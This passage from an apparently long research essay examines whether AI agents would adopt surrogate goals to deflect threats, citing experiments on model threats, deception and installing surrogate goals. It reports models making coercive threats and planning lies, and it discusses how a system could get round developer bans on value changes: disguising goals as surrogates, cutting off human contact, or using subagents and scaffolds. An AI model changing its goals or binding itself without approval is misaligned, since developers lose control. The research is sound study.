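An early start doesn't completely solve the problem. Alice may know for years that she is going to adopt a surrogate goal, and may choose her allies and advisers and build her reputation with that in mind. Each of these choices is a chance to become more stubborn at no apparent risk. Oesterheld acknowledged a version of this problem for someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years. If they expect the system to have a surrogate goal and make many earlier decisions differently as a result, such as how to train it, the same problem arises.

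The agenda leaves open which bargaining decisions an agent has to pass on to a successor that already has the surrogate goal. This depends partly on whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If participation independence is enough, Alice may only have to show that she responds to both kinds of threat in the same way. Otherwise, she has to leave the successor every decision that her expectation of deflection could have influenced.

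An older commitment doesn't necessarily rule out a surrogate goal, though. If Alice bound herself to refuse all threats before she had heard of surrogate goals, expecting deflection can't have been her reason, and her refusals meet both conditions. Bob was never going to get anything from her, and a surrogate goal would only make his failed threats less destructive. But she would have to prove when she made the commitment and what she knew at the time, because anyone who had recently decided to exploit surrogate goals would make the same claim.

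## Whether AI systems would adopt a surrogate goal unprompted

An agent can have a good reason to do something and still not do it. Many people who ought to make a will die without one, because they never thought of it or kept putting it off. An AI system that would benefit from a surrogate goal will adopt one unprompted, and gain by it, only if

1. it expects threats serious enough to prepare for;
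2. it knows about surrogate goals, or works out the idea for itself;
3. it can change its own goals, bind itself to a policy or build a successor;
4. it has some way of getting threateners to believe it; and
5. its developers permit the change, or can no longer prevent it.

If each of these five had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about a third. They probably aren't independent, since a system clever enough to foresee extortion is also more likely to think of a remedy. But being clever does little to help a system get permission, and it may make others less likely to believe the system.

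### Foresight, the idea and the means

AI systems already threaten one another in tests. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested whether a model would make unprompted threats against another model that refused to carry out a task. Anthropic's models didn't, but four models from other developers did. When the models couldn't see the study's scale of escalating measures, those four made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as the other model's peer, and in 166 of 240 as its manager.

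An agent that has been threatened has reason to expect more threats, but only if it remembers the earlier ones. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't learn from past threats and has little future to protect. It might still adopt a surrogate goal on the spot. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda discusses a target that modifies itself after the encounter begins, which could work if the threatener hasn't yet decided on a threat.

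AI systems can learn about surrogate goals more easily than they once could, because researchers have written about them publicly since 2017 and language models learn from public text. Using the idea well is harder than learning about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the models it has worked with are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks and may soon help with many more. This is the group's impression from its own work, not a measurement, and models are improving quickly.

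A system that understands the idea must still choose a suitable goal. Baumann points out that harmful acts often have side effects that a harmless substitute lacks. For instance, a punch may knock someone out so that they can't fight back. He hopes that future AI systems will settle such details by reasoning correctly about game theory and decision theory. He also suggests that threateners might explain the idea to their targets in return for a surrogate goal that is slightly easier to threaten. In the worked example, reducing the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat from 20 to 18 raises the threat's value to the threatener from 6 to 6.2, which would give it a small motive to explain the idea. A target that hesitates to take advice about its values from someone about to extort it could check the reasoning for itself.

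A language model that only answers questions can't give itself a surrogate goal by rewriting its own weights. An agent that writes software and instructs other agents can put a subagent with different instructions in charge of negotiations. Agents may also be able to bind themselves by contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate contracts about their future actions. A program enforces some of these contracts, while a judge interprets others that are written in ordinary language. A similar contract could oblige an agent to respond to a surrogate threat as it would to a default threat. But the researchers supplied the enforcement, and an agent acting alone would have to find someone to provide it.

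### Whether anyone would believe it

A language model's announcement is weak evidence of what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model planned in private, announced an action and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned over 90% of their departures from an announcement before making it. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never do as it had announced in another, so a threatener might learn little about how a model would respond to threats by looking at its honesty in, for example, trade negotiations.

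The models also disagreed about whether an announcement was a binding commitment or non-binding talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared immediately and lasted through all ten rounds. If Alice were a model that treated announcements as binding and Bob were one that didn't, she could sincerely announce that she dreads platinum spheres and he would disregard it.

Threateners may judge what an agent cares about by what most agents care about. Baumann gives the example of a fight, where your opponent assumes that a punch in the face will hurt you because it hurts people in general. If you claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more, nobody would believe you. A surrogate goal might therefore be credible only if most of the population shared it, and Baumann thinks this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals in practice.

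AI systems come in populations too, because a developer may run many copies of the same model. If the developer gives all of them a surrogate goal, a threatener who knows the model will expect any copy to have it. If a single copy adopts one unprompted, the threatener will still expect that copy to be like the others and lack the goal. A threatener who judges a copy by its population is therefore more likely to believe it has a surrogate goal if the developer installed the goal than if the copy adopted it by itself.

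An agent that others can't inspect might rely on promises they can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines safe Pareto improvements that depend on such promises, such as a promise not to take certain actions, where anyone watching the game can see a breach. A promise to concede to surrogate threats 80% of the time is harder to check, because one refusal doesn't break it. An agent could instead promise to decide by a public lottery, which would make every breach visible but also reveal exactly how likely the agent was to concede.

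### Forecasts

The most direct forecast is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, which responds to the objection that any AI system advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. The group thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so. AI systems, or the people working with them, might close off the option by mistake, and general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The group adds in a footnote that even if the option stays open, it might be used only after conflicts have broken out.

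This forecast covers a class of arrangements, regardless of who chooses them. It would come true if AI systems settled their disputes by lottery or simulated war without ever adopting surrogate goals, or if developers installed surrogate goals in all of them. The chance that an agent will adopt a surrogate goal unprompted must be lower than the chance that the forecast comes true, and the group gives no figure for either.

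Clifton was more doubtful in the Effective Altruism Foundation's earlier agenda, which expresses no confidence that AI systems will use peaceful bargaining mechanisms by default. These are strategies that avoid conflict and that rational agents would prefer to strategies that don't. Clifton gives four reasons:

- Human overseers may dictate how their systems bargain, and people don't consistently bargain rationally.
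- Training that resembles evolution may produce humanlike habits of bargaining, even in systems that decide more independently.
- Rational agents may face several cooperative solutions and fail to coordinate on one.
- Early engineering decisions, such as how transparent a system is to its counterparts, may determine which mechanisms are available later.

The two agendas' claims are compatible, since someone who put the chance of use at 70% could believe both that use is likely and that we shouldn't be confident of it. It is more useful to ask how far Clifton's reasons apply to surrogate goals in particular.

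The coordination problem is less serious here, because one agent can adopt a surrogate goal without its counterpart's agreement. But it is still a problem when many agents have similar original goals. Baumann explains that their surrogate goals would need to overlap in the same way as their original goals, and since surrogate goals are arbitrary, there is no obvious set for the agents to choose. Each agent might also prefer to deviate, for example by choosing a rarer surrogate goal, because it might then have to respond to fewer threats.

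Human involvement matters more, because conceding to a surrogate threat looks like a malfunction to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it. A business owner who saw an agent hand over money to stop a stranger from burning banknotes would probably overrule it. Once threateners learned that owners did this, the surrogate goal would no longer deflect threats.

Early choices about how a system makes decisions also matter. An agent that judges each act separately will see paying to stop someone from making a sphere as a waste, and its experience will seem to confirm this, because each refusal saves it money. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so whether future systems want to use safe Pareto improvements may depend on attitudes they inherit from earlier systems or from people.

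### How the option could be lost

An agent can rule out a surrogate goal by committing itself too early. For example, it might vow never to pay anyone to prevent a harmless event, which is exactly what a surrogate goal would require. This vow seems sensible, and a developer might impose it to protect users from scams without anyone involved having heard of surrogate goals. A vow never to give in to threats does less damage, since a surrogate goal could still make the refused threats harmless.

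The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for mistakes of this kind. The tests would check whether models endorse commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they overlook these improvements where they would clearly help. They would also check whether models look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The work is at an early stage. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the tests and the next steps after some first attempts. The group also recognizes that teaching models to put off commitments in general could do harm, because they might also put off the ones that make safe Pareto improvements possible.

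A ban on unapproved changes of values could stop even an agent that had made no such mistake from adopting a surrogate goal. In the scenario described earlier, a war has killed everyone who could have approved one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers exempt surrogate goals from the ban when consulting humans is impossible. It expects this exemption to add very little risk that the system will end up with goals its developers didn't intend.

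Developers have good reason to be wary of that exception. They forbid unapproved changes because they can't yet reliably tell a harmless change from a dangerous one, and the exception would let the AI system judge whether both conditions were satisfied. If the system's goals had already gone wrong, it could describe almost any new goal as a surrogate. An outsider could trick the system into believing that no human was left to ask, or the system could cut off communication itself. Even an honest system might add further surrogate goals to protect the first, since each would also count as a surrogate goal under the exception.

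A narrower exception could avoid much of this. Developers could choose the surrogate goal in advance and let the system activate only that one. They could also confine it to a subagent that handles negotiations and controls little else. Either precaution would require developers to think about surrogate goals while they could still be consulted, in which case they might as well install one from the start.

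A ban on changing values may also not stop an agent from becoming concession-equivalent, because the agent could instead follow a fixed policy or have software translate surrogate threats before it responds. Preventing this would require developers to also forbid the system to bind itself without approval, which they might do for much the same reasons that they ban value changes.

While humans are available, the system can ask them to give it a surrogate goal. This would still count as unprompted adoption if the system thought of it first, but the request would sound strange, and whoever received it would have to understand why an AI wanted to become averse to platinum spheres. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to explain the subject to technical staff at AI companies, and suggests including good material about safe Pareto improvements in training data.

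### Learning the goal from rewards

The agent discussed so far adopts a surrogate goal because it understands the argument for doing so. An agent might also acquire one through reinforcement learning, which trains a system to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda includes the open question of how developers could train agents to reason correctly about choosing a surrogate goal. Training could also produce the right behavior without this reasoning, but only under demanding conditions.

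Suppose the agent is trained on a reward that measures its original goals. As in the worked example, it loses 10 when it concedes, 100 when a default threat is carried out and nothing when a surrogate threat is carried out. It already concedes to 80% of default threats, and training changes only how often it concedes to surrogate threats. Its opponents may make half default threats and half surrogate threats, whatever the agent does. Or they may adapt, making whichever kind of threat is worth more to them 95% of the time and the other kind 5% of the time.

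| How often the agent concedes to surrogate threats | Average loss per threat, scripted opponents | Average loss per threat, adaptive opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| 75% | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 14.0 | 10.4 |

Against scripted opponents, every concession to a surrogate threat is wasted, so training teaches the agent to ignore these threats. Only opponents who respond to its conduct can make the surrogate goal pay. If a surrogate threat costs them 18 to carry out and the agent concedes to it with probability x, it is worth

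10x − 0.5 × 18(1 − x) = 19x − 9

to them. This exceeds the 6 they expect from a default threat once x is above about 79%, which is why the agent's loss falls so sharply between the third and fourth rows.

Even with adaptive opponents, training may never get that far. An agent that starts by ignoring surrogate threats does slightly worse with each small increase in its concessions, until they pass 79%. Training that proceeds by small improvements would therefore leave them at zero. Opponents with different costs and levels of confidence would switch at different points, making the drop more gradual, but the early increases might still go unrewarded.

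Timing is another obstacle, because the threatener has already chosen its threat by the time the agent responds. Refusing a surrogate threat therefore always leaves the agent 10 better off in that encounter. If training rewards each response only for what follows in the same encounter, the agent will learn to refuse, even against opponents that adapt. To avoid this, the reward also has to include the results of later encounters, in which opponents act on what they have seen the agent do.

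Some language models may start on the favorable side of the drop. Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Such a model already treats every object the way Alice treats the sphere. Adaptive opponents would soon exploit this by choosing threats that have no downside for them, which are worth 8 to them in the worked example instead of 6. Training would then have to teach the model to resist all harmless threats except one suitable kind, and nothing in the reward directs it to the kind that future threateners will choose.

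### Installing the goal in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experimental work on surrogate goals when they published theirs in April 2026. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money, and the main test was whether models responded to surrogate threats as they usually did to default threats. GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios, which the researchers then filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The default threat is to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum.

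They first had to adjust the models' ordinary behavior. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial because they would treat both kinds of threat alike. Models sometimes also gave in to pointless threats, which would have made it hard to tell whether a surrogate goal had any effect. The researchers therefore told the models to act rationally and only for the user's benefit, to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore silly ones. One example of a silly threat was an agent saying it would waste its own resources on useless actions. A threat to burn money is of this kind, so the baseline can't show whether a model would have adopted the surrogate goal unprompted.

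The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one, and gave examples of how to tell surrogate threats from other messages.
- **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 further on sample responses. In the most successful version, these were the model's own responses to default threats, which the researchers paired with the matching surrogate threats.
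- **A three-step scaffold**, meaning software that calls the model several times, had it detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding default threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate context.
- **A scaffold with trained translation** used the same steps, with a version of GPT-3.5 that had further training in translating threats.

The table ranks the methods and shows their side effects in the 1,216 non-threat situations. The percentages are rough because the researchers derived them from average squared differences.

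| Method | Match with usual responses to default threats | Change in non-threat situations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | A little over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffold | Close second | 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The scaffold did better than the simple prompt whether or not its translation step was trained. Fine-tuning and the scaffold also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because Claude refused more questions.

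Fine-tuning a model on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on those of the more powerful GPT-4. This fits the purpose of a surrogate goal, which is to have the agent concede as it would have without the goal, not as a more capable negotiator would. The model's own responses used for training never mentioned surrogate goals, so it learned what to do without learning why, much as it might through reinforcement learning.

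The scaffold works because it hides from the responding step that the threat is harmless. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal by its own reasoning knows that the sphere is harmless, which may make it less willing to give in. It could get around this by building the scaffold itself and leaving its responses to a subagent that sees only translated threats. For a present-day agent that can write code, this may be the most practical way to adopt a surrogate goal, as long as nobody threatens it in ways that are hard to translate. Oesterheld and colleagues mention, for example, threats among three parties, where a default threat against one might draw in another but a simple surrogate threat would not.

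The tests used models from 2023 and 2024. More recent models may follow the simple prompt much better and notice more quickly that a threat is harmless. Because the researchers installed the goal, the tests can't show whether a model would choose it. The check on the models' other values used 197 statements, but only three came from a set about resisting changes to one's goals, which is far too few to show how a model would regard such a change.

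### How newer models respond to threats

Tests of newer models show that they still bargain badly enough that they could benefit from surrogate goals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Conflict came sooner when both sides were highly credible.

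Targets that rarely concede gain more from deflection. If the agent in the worked example conceded to only 20% of threats, and threateners persisted, it would lose an average of 42 per threat without a surrogate goal and 6 with one that deflected 90% of them. Payne's models don't seem to have looked for a way to make the fighting less destructive by agreement, but adopting a new goal wasn't among the moves the simulation offered them. Some scenarios also penalized backing down, because allies might then defect, so the results may not be much guide to how an AI assistant would respond to blackmail. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this simulation, Project Kahn, among the settings where it may test models' use of safe Pareto improvements.

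Bargaining also fails when much less is at stake. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents schedule meetings for their users. An agent told to use coercion got its preferred time in 53.5% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly, but another 44.7% ended with no meeting. The 44.7% figure may be too high because these negotiations allowed fewer turns than the others. Many failed because the target offered a compromise and the coercing agent held out for more. In the study's other tests, targets that refused usually named the threat and said it had no bearing on their decision.

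Ignoring threats could make an agent more or less likely to adopt a surrogate goal. An agent that ignores every threat already treats default and surrogate threats alike, so it could adopt the goal without learning to concede to anything new. But if it regards threats as irrelevant to its decisions, it may never consider what would happen if someone carried one out, or look for a way to limit the harm.

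None of these experiments let a model prepare for extortion by changing its own goals. A direct test would put an agent through a series of extortion attempts and let it rewrite the instructions that govern its later negotiations, without ever mentioning surrogate goals. In half the trials, threateners could read those instructions before choosing a threat. An agent that understood deflection would be more likely to add a surrogate goal in those trials than in the rest, where the goal would gain it nothing because threateners couldn't see it.
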